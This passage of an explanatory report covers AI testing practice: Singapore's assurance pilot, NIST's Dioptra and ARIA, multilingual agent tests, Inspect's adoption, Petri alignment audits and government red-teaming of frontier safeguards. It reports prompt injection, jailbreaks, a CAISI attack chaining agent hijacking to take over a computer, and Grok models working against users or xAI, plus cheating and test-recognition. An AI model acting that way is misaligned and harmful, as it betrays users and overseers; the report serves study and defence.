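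The company then sets a pass mark before anyone sees the results, so that nobody can adjust the mark to fit the results. IMDA describes two main kinds. A *hard gate* is for harm so serious that even rare failures are unacceptable. A *comparative threshold* requires the application to do at least as well as something else, such as human staff or its previous version. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, has a default pass mark of 95% safe responses, but a single failure in a high-stakes case still calls for investigation.

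The broadband company decides that the chatbot fails if it leaks another customer's data even once. It also allows the chatbot to refuse no more than 5% of legitimate requests.

No public benchmark can contain this company's customer records, so the auditor writes 400 prompts designed to extract data and 100 legitimate ones. The auditor also adds invented customers to a test copy of the database, with phone numbers that appear nowhere else, known as *canary phrases*. Most of the 400 prompts name one of these customers. Sometimes the auditor asks for the phone number directly, sometimes provides a form with only the number left to fill in, and sometimes works up to the request over several messages.

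A text search finds any canary number in the answers. An AI judge looks for less obvious leaks, such as a hint that a customer has missed payments, and a person checks some of its decisions. The auditor also counts the times the chatbot gives out a wrong address, because it failed to refuse the request even though nothing leaked.

| Version | Leaks in 400 attempts | Refusals of 100 legitimate requests | Result |
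|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 3 | Fail |
| Filter blocks every phone number and address | 0 | 12 | Fail |
| Chatbot can look up only the logged-in customer's record | 0 | 3 | Pass |

The original version answered 98.5% of the leak prompts safely, which would meet Litmus's default pass mark but fails the hard gate. Five of the six leaks came from the 50 half-completed forms, which helps the programmers look for the cause. Their first repair stops the leaks but also stops customers from checking their own details. The second works better because the chatbot no longer receives other people's data. According to IMDA, the most effective protection is to keep sensitive data away from the application.

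Even then, no leaks in 400 attempts means only that the auditor can be 95% confident that the leak rate for similar prompts is below about 0.75%. At 200 such attempts a day, that would still allow one or two leaks a day. The programmers also used these prompts to repair the chatbot, so the auditor should write new ones before signing off.

Moonshot could provide a quick first check of an application. AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* describes Moonshot's Data Disclosure test, in which the tester connects the application, supplies an AI judge and chooses how many prompts to run. Moonshot then grades the application from A to E. Because the grade depends on an overall score, a chatbot with a few serious leaks could still get a good grade, and the auditor would have to look for the leaks in the detailed results.

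### Singapore's assurance pilot

In February 2025 IMDA and the foundation launched a pilot pairing 17 organisations that had AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. About half of the 33 were based in Singapore and the rest in eight other places, including the UK, the US and France. The applications included Changi Airport's chatbot, a tool for screening job candidates and an assistant for investigating money laundering. A person checked the output of twelve of the applications.

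The organisers did not ask for the test results, so the pilot is evidence about how to test applications, not how safe they are. The AI Verify Foundation (2025) reports that finding suitable test data was a challenge in 13 of the 17 cases. Testers used standard benchmarks for only five applications, mostly to check for general problems such as toxic content. They more often wrote data for the particular application or simulated unusual situations. They used AI judges for marking in 14 cases and people in 13, often together.

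Testing the steps inside an application can help explain its errors. For example, Changi General Hospital's application summarises medical reports and recommends follow-up for each patient. The testing firm Softserve compared the application's final text with an expert's version. It also checked whether the model had extracted the right facts from the reports, and whether the recommendation followed from those facts under the official medical guideline. If a recommendation is wrong, these two extra checks help show whether the application misread the report or misapplied the guideline.

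Many tests took 50 to 100 hours of staff time over two to four weeks. Most used a few hundred test cases, which is too few to find rare failures reliably. A failure that happens 0.01% of the time has only a 3% chance of appearing in 300 prompts. In an essay for the pilot's report, a co-founder of Guardrails AI, one of the testing firms, estimated that about 10,000 prompts would catch such a failure with 99.99% confidence. That estimate is far too low, because 10,000 prompts have only a 63% chance of producing the failure at least once. Reaching 99.99% confidence would take about 92,000 prompts.

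Afterwards, participants asked for common standards, so that two firms testing the same system would reach the same result. Some also wanted an accreditation scheme for testers, according to AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*.

### Dioptra and ARIA

NIST's *Dioptra* is a platform for running and recording experiments on AI models, including tests of how well the models resist attack. Development of the public code began in 2022, and NIST released the first full version in July 2024. SC Media's *NIST releases open source platform for AI safety testing* reports that this version added a web interface and a record of everything used in an experiment, so that others can repeat the experiment.

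Dioptra covers three kinds of attack. Suppose an insurer uses a model to assess photographs of damaged cars. In an *evasion* attack, a fraudster alters a photograph slightly so that the model assesses the damage incorrectly. In a *poisoning* attack, someone slips false examples into the training data. In an *oracle* attack, someone queries the model repeatedly to learn about its workings or its training data. A tester can measure the model's accuracy before and after an attack, then repeat the experiment with a defence in place.

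NIST intends Dioptra for developers, auditors, and buyers assessing a model before they acquire it. Dioptra has reached version 1.1.0, and work on it continues. It seems better suited to the insurer's model than to the broadband chatbot, whose leaks came from how the company had connected the chatbot to its records.

NIST's other programme, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), examines what happens when people use an application. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes its pilot, in which five organisations submitted seven applications. The pilot used three harmless tasks, each standing in for a more serious risk. In one, the application had to discuss television series without giving away the plot, which stood in for protecting private or dangerous information. A meal planner had to respect dietary needs, and a travel planner had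 to avoid stating falsehoods confidently.

NIST tested at three levels. *Model testing* used a fixed list of prompts, *red-teaming* used people trying to break the application's rules, and *field testing* used people trying to get something useful done. Annotators then labelled the conversations, and the human testers answered questionnaires. NIST (2025) published these example scores, where 10 is the greatest risk:

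| Application | Model testing | Red-teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

For red-teaming and field testing, the score is the average of the annotators' labels and the testers' opinions. In each example, the overall score is the worst of the scores for fixed prompts, red-teaming and field testing. The travel planner looked almost faultless on fixed prompts but did worse once people used it. The meal planner did worst on the fixed prompts, which asked for a barbecue menu under conditions such as a nut allergy. Each of the three applications did worst at a different level, so testing at only one level would have missed the worst result for two of them.

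The fixed lists had only three to eight prompts each, and the scores can't be used to compare applications. In 111 of the 741 judgements on whether an application had broken a rule, the annotators couldn't tell.

ARIA is not a certification scheme (GovCIO Media & Research, *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*). In September 2026, NIST published a planning manual for organisations that want to run ARIA-style tests. In August, it had issued a draft of a broader method for designing tests, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which was open for comment until 6 October.

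### Japan's guide and tool

Japan's institute published a red-teaming guide in 2024 for organisations that develop or provide systems built on language models. It covers planning, attacking the system, and reporting the results with a plan for improvements. A company that rents its model can't retrain it, but can use the plan to improve its own filters and permissions. The institute has also released an open-source evaluation tool to accompany its separate guide on which aspects of safety to assess.

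### The joint testing exercises

The Network's members have tested models together to see whether their methods work across languages and countries. Singapore, Japan and the UK led an exercise to test whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). All the Network's other founding members except the US also took part.

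The same nine members later tested agents. The UK led the part on cybersecurity, and Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Singapore's part in detail. That part covered English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu, with 156 tasks in each language. Singapore's staff ran two models as agents in Moonshot, using imitation tools, and people in the participating countries marked the results.

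| Kind of task | Example | How the agent passes |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious request | Find a fake passport | It refuses outright |
| Harmless request with a hidden instruction | Read a file that contains an order to send private data to a stranger | It doesn't carry out the hidden instruction |
| Harmless request that is unclear or risky | Send information to a person who shares a name with someone else | It asks which person, or finds a safe way to finish |

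The larger model passed 46% of tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% depending on the language. The smaller one averaged 23%, ranging from 14% to 35%. Pass rates were slightly higher in English overall, but only because of the larger model's results.

The larger agent may not have done harm in all of the 54% of tasks it failed, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless request or by being unable to use a tool. In English, about 30% of harmless tasks went wrong in execution. Some passes are also doubtful, because an agent sometimes copied a hidden instruction as ordinary text without recognising it as an instruction. Each model attempted the tasks only once per language, and a difference of two percentage points is about three tasks.

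Two other models acted as judges. The larger judge disagreed with the human markers on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one on 23–41%. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judges were usually more lenient than the human markers, although both were stricter in Mandarin. In one task, the user told the agent to move money from stolen accounts, and the judges classified the request as harmless. Judges also passed some agents that had begun a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, which the markers counted as partial compliance. A company that relied on such a judge alone would probably overestimate its agent's safety.

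The judges' errors explain only part of the disagreement, because the human markers sometimes disagreed among themselves, for instance about whether it is safe to send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. Seah and colleagues advise testers to settle such cases before marking begins. They also recommend reading the agent's steps as well as its final answer.

Translation also caused failures unrelated to safety. If a translator changed a person's name in the task but not in the imitation database, the agent could not find the record. Imitation tools also need to work like the real ones. Agents used the normal search commands for GitHub, but the imitation version did not support them. Similar faults could easily affect a company that translates its English tests for customers abroad.

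### What application tests add and what they miss

Application tests can reveal that the broadband chatbot could open the wrong customer's record, which AISI's tests of a frontier model would not. They can also find invented company policies, needless refusals and answers that offend local customs. The company can repair many of these faults itself.

Application tests show much less about what the underlying model could do if someone else used it. The broadband company probably can't switch off the developer's safeguards, and it has no reason to pay for 50-million-token hacking attempts. Its chatbot could pass every test in the Starter Kit even if another product built on the same model could help someone break into a network.

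The two kinds of testing overlap more when an application acts on its own. A chatbot that can issue refunds needs tests of its refund rules, but testers also need to run it in a sandbox and read the transcripts carefully, as with the coding agent. The pilot provides limited experience with such applications, since only three of its 17 used a model to direct an agent's work.

### Figures on use

The published figures mostly count programme participants, not regular users of the tools. The pilot is weak evidence that testing firms use Moonshot, because most ran their own proprietary platforms and the rest relied on custom scripts and their existing software. The clearest documented use of Moonshot is by Singapore's own institute, in the exercise on agents.

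DataRobot, which sells AI software, said in a statement quoted by OpenGov Asia (2024) that it was integrating Moonshot into its platform, but did not say how many customers were using Moonshot. The AI Verify Foundation had 120 members when Moonshot launched and 200 after the pilot, though organisations can join without using its software. More than 60 companies commented on the draft Starter Kit, which shows interest in the guidance but not how many companies now follow it.

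## Use of the tools by outside evaluators and governments

AISI reports that governments, companies and researchers around the world use Inspect. This could mean anything from a student downloading it once to a minister acting on a score it produced.

### How to judge a claim of adoption

Claims of adoption can be ranked on a rising scale:

| Step | Typical evidence | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
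| Downloaded or starred | Download counters, bookmarks ("stars") on GitHub | Whether a person ever ran the software |
| Tried | Bug reports, accounts of a trial | Whether the person kept using it |
| Built upon | Published code that needs the software, counts of contributors | Whether anyone runs that code |
| Used in published results | Reports that name the software, public logs | Whether the results influenced anyone |
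| Relied on for a decision | A release, delay, purchase or ban that cites a result | How much the result mattered beside other evidence |

A contributor count includes both people who wrote a whole sandbox and people who corrected a spelling mistake, and it never falls when people leave. Testimonials can support any step, so it matters who gave and collected them. Arcadia Impact included eight in its request for funding to maintain Inspect Evals. Five came from AISI staff and three from volunteer contributors, so they are little evidence of use elsewhere.

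These are the latest public figures for Inspect:

| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Code contributors | Over 50 (November 2024) | Over 240 (June 2026) |
| Ready-made tests | Over 90 (September 2025) | Over 200 (June 2026) |
| Downloads in a month | 1.9 million (about August 2025) | 3.7 million (late summer 2026) |
| Total downloads | | 115.5 million (late summer 2026) |

Part of the growth in the number of tests is due to what is counted: UK AISI's published list includes tests from a separate package, Inspect Harbor, as well as those in Inspect Evals.

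### Why the download counts are so high

The latest download figures come from pepy.tech's live counter for *inspect-ai*, and the 2025 figure comes from Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source software. Machines probably account for most of the downloads, since far fewer than 3.7 million people test AI models.

Many programming teams have a server that rebuilds and checks their software after every change. The server often starts from an empty machine and downloads every package again. If ten programmers each make four changes a day, and the server checks each change on three versions of Python, they generate 120 downloads a day, or about 2,600 in a working month. About 1,400 such teams would account for all 3.7 million downloads.

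PyPI Stats, another counter, includes these automated downloads in all its figures and has no easy way to separate them. It does try to exclude *mirrors*, which are copies of the entire Python package index that fetch each new release automatically. The index itself shows no download counts, partly because they are "highly inaccurate", according to the Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads*. Counts can also be too low, for example when an organisation downloads Inspect once to an internal server and installs it from there on 500 machines.

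The pepy.tech figures also suggest heavy automated use. The most downloaded version over the previous quarter was an old one, although a person who installs Inspect normally gets the newest. The version figures imply about 24 million downloads that quarter, so downloads must have averaged about ten million a month in the first two months before falling to 3.7 million in the third. The number of people using Inspect is unlikely to have dropped by almost two-thirds in a month, but a few large automated jobs could have stopped. The apparent doubling since 2025 therefore isn't good evidence of growth.

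Stars can mislead in the opposite direction. Hawk, the platform on which METR runs its evaluations, had only 52 in August 2026.

### Apollo Research's switch

Apollo Research had built its own lightweight test software over about a year and used it to run tens of thousands of test items. In *Apollo is adopting Inspect*, the organization explains why it then considered giving up that software.

Apollo's main reason for switching was to make it easier to work with others. Evaluators were separately solving the same problems, such as running tests at scale and building secure sandboxes, and Apollo's staff had found it painful to convert their tests into partners' formats. With common software, teams could more easily exchange tests, compare code and discuss methods. Apollo's staff also wanted to support good open-source tools for the field.

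They had four worries:

- They would lose control over basic design. Their own software put a high priority on *type safety*, which catches errors where one part of a program passes another the wrong kind of data, and Inspect did not.
- A general tool might be more complicated to use and debug than one built for a single team.
- New features would depend on somebody else's priorities.
- Moving the existing tests might take weeks and would introduce new bugs.

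Apollo then spent three months building and running tests in Inspect at scale. Its staff hit various problems but judged none of them fundamental. Inspect could handle their existing work and had features that their own software lacked, including web browsing tools and a way to approve an agent's actions. Inspect's developers also impressed them, often answering complex questions within hours and adding many requested features by the next morning. Apollo's staff expected the developers to maintain Inspect for at least a few years.

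Apollo decided to retire its own software and build all new tests in Inspect. The announcement is undated, but it uses the name AISI had until February 2025.

Apollo's switch to Inspect is better evidence than praise, because Apollo gave up working software and took on the work of moving. In June 2026, the UK AI Security Institute wrote that Apollo had cited "features which would take us months to build ourselves", specifically secure sandboxes and interpretability tools (tools for studying a model's internal workings). That summary makes Inspect sound more complete than it was. Apollo had written that it *expected* Inspect to add such features, so it was relying on the developers as much as on the existing software.

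### METR's switch

METR had more to give up, because in 2023 it had built Vivaria, a web application that let its staff start agents on central servers, watch them work and comment on what they did. METR's *Comparison with Inspect*, last updated in August 2024, lists what each program could do that the other couldn't. Vivaria let a person approve each action before the agent took it, or return the agent to an earlier point and rerun it with different settings. It could also limit an agent's tokens, cost and time. Inspect let users send log files to anyone and was better suited to simple question-and-answer tests.

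At that time METR was considering turning Vivaria into a tool for managing many copies of Inspect, but METR's *Vivaria* now says that METR is moving its own work to Inspect, winding down new development of Vivaria, and recommending Inspect for new projects. By the time of this move, Inspect had gained human approval and most of the limits it had lacked.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reports how the move affected METR's results. METR ran five models on the same tasks in both programs and estimated each model's time horizon, defined here as the length of task that the model completes half the time.

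| Model | Vivaria (minutes) | Inspect (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 |

When METR compared the models' scores task by task, only GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria than in Inspect. METR suspects that Vivaria's prompts and agent program suited these two models slightly better. On METR's revised set of 228 tasks, the three models it ran in both Vivaria and Inspect had nearly the same time horizons in each. For o3, the time horizon was 116 minutes in Vivaria and 119 in Inspect.

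METR changed its tasks at the same time as it switched its software to Inspect. With the new tasks and software, the time horizon of leading models released since 2023 appeared to double every 131 days instead of every 165. METR needed the parallel runs to tell whether the faster trend came from the tasks or from Inspect. It attributes most of the changes in its estimates to the tasks and to chance.

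Hawk, which METR built to run Inspect in the cloud, is also public. According to METR's *Installing the CLI*, METR's own installations use "lightly-patched forks" (slightly modified copies) of Inspect. In a statement published by AISI, a METR engineer called Inspect "absolutely central" to METR's evaluations. The code and published results make that claim credible.

### Epoch AI and research papers

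Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, runs its own tests in Inspect and documents this use in unusual detail. It adapted its version of GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from Inspect Evals, but wrote its own Inspect version of FrontierMath. It publishes the code for its tests and, for most of them, logs that show every answer and how Inspect scored it. For FrontierMath, however, it shows answers to only ten public questions.

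Epoch's readers can use those logs to investigate a disputed score. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch averaged 55% over 16 runs. Epoch attributes the gap to differences in settings, but it can't identify them because developers often don't publish their prompts.

Some research papers also report results from Inspect, such as McFadyen and colleagues' study of token budgets. Papers are weaker evidence of independent adoption when AISI staff helped write them or build the test, as with AgentHarm. Outsiders have also built on Inspect without reporting results. *Porting MACHIAVELLI to Inspect* describes how a researcher rewrote a benchmark of unethical behaviour by agents, hoping more evaluators would run it. UK AISI's *Inspect Extensions* includes a tool from CIMO Labs for correcting autograder scores. Neither source shows how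 many people use the rewritten benchmark or the tool.

### CAISI and other institutes

CAISI is the clearest case of another government using Inspect. According to its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), CAISI runs evaluations with Inspect and also built its search for cheating on it. In that search, several AI reviewers read each transcript and rate their confidence that the model cheated from 1 to 10. CAISI reported the cases with an average rating of at least 5.

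CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports results from tests run in Inspect on an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. CAISI's staff rewrote ExploitBench, a test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks, to run in Inspect. GLM-5.2 captured 21% of the available flags, compared with 57% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. For FrontierScience, a science test, the staff used the ready-made version in AISI's public listing, and GLM-5.2 scored 75% to Mythos Preview's 83%. They concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, but only about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from six months earlier.

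There is less evidence that other governments use the tools. AISI states that "other government institutions" have adopted Inspect but doesn't name them. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) describes a joint exercise in February 2025 in which AISI ran hacking tests on the model Mistral Large in Inspect. The model attempted each of Cybench's 40 challenges ten times in English and ten times in Korean. AISI also gave it 13,000 prompts from a test developed by France, ten times each. Staff from Australia, the US, Singapore and the European Commission helped to analyse the results, though reading another institute's logs is a much smaller commitment than running tests. Japan used the data to compare Japanese with English.

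The EU's AI Office was one of three Network members that ran the hacking tests for agents in the next exercise, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). AISI led that part, so the three probably used Inspect. Seah and colleagues report that Singapore used Moonshot for its part, and that France and South Korea tried variations of their own. Korea AISI lists both Moonshot and Inspect as the Network's tools for joint testing.

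It is much harder to find public evidence that an outside evaluator's Inspect result settled a decision. The nearest case may be CAISI's 2025 assessment of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which CAISI probably ran in Inspect. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* warns that the models may endanger application developers, consumers and national security. The US Commerce Secretary cited the findings publicly, but that does not show that they led to a ban or a purchase. AISI runs many of its frontier tests in Inspect and shares findings with companies and governments, so such decisions may well have been made privately.

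### The risk of sharing one codebase

When several evaluators get the same score, the agreement is stronger evidence if they used separate software, because evaluators who all run the same code may be repeating the same mistake.

Suppose a model can answer 80% of a certain kind of question, and three evaluators each test it on a different set of 100. Each score has a standard error of four points, and averaging all three reduces that to 2.3. But if a fault in the scorer they share marks one in ten correct answers as wrong, all three will score the model at about 72%. Adding more evaluators would make the average more precise, but it would still be about eight points too low.

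The Network's first joint test shows how separate software can expose a fault. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes how the British, American and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B on school maths problems, using both Moonshot and Inspect. Their scores differed by more than five points. The three teams compared code and transcripts and found that they had used different token limits and different methods of extracting answers from the model's text. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the UK's 94.8% and the US's 96.4%. If all three had started with the settings that produced 89.9%, their scores would have agreed and they would have had no reason to look for a fault.

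For the hacking tests three months later, the Network agreed in advance to use Inspect and a common set of prompts. This saved time, but it also removed the disagreement that had exposed the earlier faults.

Inspect has had faults of this kind. In autumn 2026 UK AISI listed a fix for a fault in which a blank option in a multiple-choice question could shift the answer letters, so that a correct reply no longer matched the target. A bad release, caused by a mistake or by an attacker using a maintainer's stolen password, could also spread quickly. In 2025 the package had only two listed maintainers.

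Shared design choices are harder to notice than bugs because nothing is broken. METR's estimate for GPT-4o fell by about a third when METR moved from Vivaria to Inspect. If every evaluator used the same agent program, a model that worked badly with it would look weaker in all their reports.

Several existing practices reduce the risk of shared faults. Before relying on its own set-up for GLM-5.2, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's scores on two benchmarks. This would catch many faults, unless Z.ai's testers had made the same mistake. Epoch writes some of its own tests. METR's modified copies of Inspect probably help less, because lightly changed copies keep most of the original's faults. NIST urges evaluators to use AI tools to review transcripts, because spot checks can miss rare problems. A reviewer who sees a correct answer scored as zero can find the fault even if every other evaluator has it too.

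Public code also lets all users benefit when one of them finds a fault. Generality Labs, the London non-profit that now maintains the collection, asks users who find a faulty test to upload their logs (*inspect-evals 0.30.0*, 2026). It accepts code only from contributors it has approved in advance. This should keep out careless changes, but it also means an outsider who finds a fault can't simply submit a repair.

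Going back to separate private software would probably make matters worse, because each team would have its own bugs and fewer people to find them. An easier precaution is to check the most important results with a second program. For example, before an auditor reports that a coding model can't break into a small firm's network, a colleague could rerun a sample of the failed attempts in software that shares no code with Inspect.

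## Use of the tools inside AI companies

AI companies mostly publish scores, which don't show what software they used, whereas outside evaluators often publish code and logs that do. When the UK AI Security Institute described Inspect's users in June 2026, it mentioned companies in general but named only Apollo Research and METR, which both test models built by other organisations. In the same announcement, Inspect's creator, Allaire, said the tool was meant to help governments, researchers and "labs" work together, but did not name any labs.

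According to the companies' own documents, Anthropic and xAI use tests or software that government institutes built at least in part, and several developers have let the institutes test their models. Some web pages claim that Anthropic, Google and Meta use Inspect, but they cite no source, and the companies' documents don't fully support the claim.

### The record by company

Much of the evidence comes from *system cards*, the safety reports that developers publish with new models.

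| Developer | What it has documented | Date | Evidence that its own staff use government-built tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Uses Petri, which runs on Inspect, to assess every new Claude model | Since Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | Strong for Petri, indirect for Inspect |
| Anthropic | Publishes scores on a hijacking test that AISI and CAISI helped to make | September 2026 | Weak, because another company ran the test |
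| xAI | Publishes scores on AgentHarm, which AISI co-built | November 2025, April 2026 | Strong for the test, none for Inspect |
| xAI | Built its own audit tool from Petri | April 2026 | Strong for Petri, indirect for Inspect |
| OpenAI | Gave AISI and CAISI access and fixed flaws they found | 2025 | None |
| Google DeepMind | Agreed to joint research with AISI and priority access for it | December 2025 | None |
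| Microsoft | Agreed to develop testing methods with AISI and CAISI | May 2026 | None so far |

"None" means that the documents behind that row don't settle the question. The table doesn't cover every system card, so it can't show that OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft avoids these tools. Nor can it show this for Meta, Amazon or the Chinese developers, which it omits.

UK AISI says it found in July 2026 that two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI didn't need the developers' help to test them, so the result doesn't show how Z.ai and DeepSeek test their own models.

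Outside evaluators probably use Inspect quite often to test frontier models. Google DeepMind credits Apollo Research with testing Gemini 3, and Anthropic credits METR with testing Mythos 5.1. Both evaluators now use Inspect. However, this is external use, and staff at Google and Anthropic may never have used the software themselves.

### Petri, Anthropic's link to Inspect

Anthropic's fellowship programme developed Petri, which the company released in October 2025. Petri tests *alignment*, meaning whether a model behaves as its developer intends, and looks for tendencies such as deception or flattering the user.

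It uses three AI models. The *auditor* sets up a situation and runs the conversation, the *target* is the model under test, and the *judge* scores the result. The company with the coding model might give the auditor a one-paragraph instruction to find out whether the agent hides a failed test from a hurried engineer. The auditor would invent the engineer, write the agent's hidden instructions and make up the results of the agent's commands. If the agent behaved well, the auditor could go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. The judge would then score the transcript from 1 to 10 on up to 38 kinds of behaviour and cite the messages behind each score.

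Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes a default set of more than 170 such instructions, with up to 30 turns for each. A full audit can therefore exceed 5,000 turns and usually takes a few hours. Because the auditor can rewind the conversation and push harder, a bad score shows that someone could lead the model into bad behaviour, but it is a poor guide to how often the model behaves that way in ordinary work.

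The Decoder reported when Petri came out that it was based on Inspect, and testers start a Petri audit with the same command as any other Inspect test. Anthropic states that Petri has been part of the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The public version of Petri runs on Inspect, which is AISI's software, so Anthropic's staff very likely use Inspect before each release. However, Anthropic doesn't say whether they use the public version, and they could have a private one that runs on something else. Petri tests only behaviour, so its use doesn't show what software Anthropic uses to test models on hacking or biology.

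AISI has also adopted a tool from an AI company, making Anthropic's Petri a major part of how it tests whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic later handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, so that the tool would be independent of any AI developer and outsiders would trust its results. Meridian now develops it with AISI's Red Team, though AISI's list of Inspect extensions still credits Petri to Anthropic.

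A government institute therefore helps maintain a test that Anthropic applies to its own models. This is probably the closest sharing of tools between a frontier developer and a government so far, but it makes agreement between their results less informative. If AISI and Anthropic both ran Petri's standard scenarios on a new Claude model with the same judge, they could easily miss the same problems. AISI would learn more from scenarios that Anthropic had never seen.

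Petri's developers have also tried to stop models from recognising its tests. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures against this in January, along with 70 new scenarios. The third version has an add-on called Dish, which can run a test with the product's real hidden instructions and the software around the model. An outside evaluator would have to ask the developer for both, so the company can probably run more realistic tests than its auditor can.

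### What xAI learned from its tests

xAI describes its audit software as an internal tool "built off of Petri 2.0". Its staff wrote the starting scenarios by hand, and the tool turned them into detailed situations that put pressure on the model. The April 2026 system card compares three versions of Grok:

| Behaviour in the audit | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated with misuse when acting as an agent | 16% | 24% | 18% |
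| Cooperated when the system prompt encouraged misuse | 16% | 20% | 32% |
| Worked against the user | 23% | 22% | 14% |
| Worked against xAI | 12% | 12% | 4% |

Three of the four rates fell between Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20. The exception was cooperation under a harmful system prompt, which xAI attributes to training the model to follow system prompts better. xAI's staff also put a fixed set of jailbreaks in the system prompt of an ordinary chat, but this test didn't reveal the weakness, as Grok 4.20 answered 0% of the harmful requests. A company that had run only this test would have thought the problem was solved, although the two tests use different scenarios, so their rates aren't directly comparable.

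xAI's use of AgentHarm was more limited, because it ran the test without jailbreaks. A known attack sharply raised most models' harm scores in the original study, so a criminal would quite possibly do much better against Grok than its 30% violation rate suggests. A company can adopt a government's test and leave out the harder half of it.

AgentHarm was written for Inspect, but xAI doesn't mention Inspect and may have copied the tasks into its own software. AgentDojo, the other public agent test in the card, is weaker evidence of government influence because xAI cites the original paper, not CAISI's extended version.

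### A hijacking test made with two governments

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says Anthropic ran most of its tests in-house. One exception is a test of agent hijacking, which Anthropic calls prompt injection. Gray Swan built this test with AISI, CAISI and several developers, and runs it. The test has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Gray Swan chose the attacks from its public competitions because they worked on many models.

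The results show the chance that at least one attack succeeds within a given number of attempts. For Fable 5.1, it was 0.1% after one attempt and 1% after 15. After 15 attempts, it was 4.8% for the earlier Opus 5, 6.5% for Fable 5, and 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

Anthropic's models look far ahead, but the companies' models weren't all tested under the same conditions. Gray Swan tested Claude with Anthropic's blocking filters on but without its special protections against hijacking. It tested other companies' models through their public services, which may or may not have extra protection. When a filter flagged a request to Fable 5.1, the older Opus 4.8 answered instead, which happened in 23% of runs. This substitution doesn't seem to explain Fable 5.1's low rate of successful attacks, since attacks succeeded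 in one of 1,653 runs with Opus 4.8 and four of 5,471 with Fable 5.1. However, five successes are too few to show a modest difference between the two models.

The origin of the attacks matters more. Competitors tailor attacks to the models in the competition, so those models tend to do worse on the resulting test. Anthropic therefore reports only models that didn't take part. That makes the comparison fairer, but the 1% then measures resistance to attacks designed for other models. Attacks written for Fable 5.1 itself might succeed far more often, as they did when CAISI and AISI targeted Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

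In this card, Anthropic also announced a stricter rule that external evaluations must now run with its blocking filters on. If the rule covers government institutes, they can no longer measure what a new Claude model could do for someone who had got past the filters. AISI's hacking tests in July were meant to measure this.

### Acting on a government's findings

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, both published on 12 September 2025, describe about a year of each company's work with the two institutes.

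| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What the institutes attacked | AISI: safeguards against biological misuse. CAISI: the security of ChatGPT Agent | AISI and CAISI: filters that detect jailbreaks |
| Access | Unreleased safeguards, models with some protections removed, internal policies, the monitors' written reasoning | Early filters, models with anything from no protection to full protection, design documents, the filters' scores |
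| Flaws | More than a dozen reports from AISI, two flaws from CAISI | Several kinds, with no total |
| Repairs | Changes to the product, to the enforcement of its rules and to the training of its filters | Patches, better detection and one redesign |

AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The two teams met about once a week. AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and AISI would attack again. A single test just before release would have left no time to check the repairs, though it could have found some of the same flaws.

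CAISI staff found two ordinary software flaws in ChatGPT Agent and at first thought that attackers couldn't use them because other protections stood in the way. They then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, and the full attack worked about half the time. It could have let someone remotely control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

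Anthropic made its most substantial repair after a universal jailbreak disguised harmful conversations from its filters. Its engineers redesigned the safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack, rather than just teaching the filters to recognise that one disguise. This was probably worth more than several of the smaller repairs together.

OpenAI claims less than CEPA, which says the company fixed every weakness before releasing GPT-5. OpenAI writes that it *triaged* AISI's reports, meaning it assessed each one and decided what to do about it. It lists the kinds of fixes that followed but doesn't say that it fixed everything or give a date by which it made the fixes.

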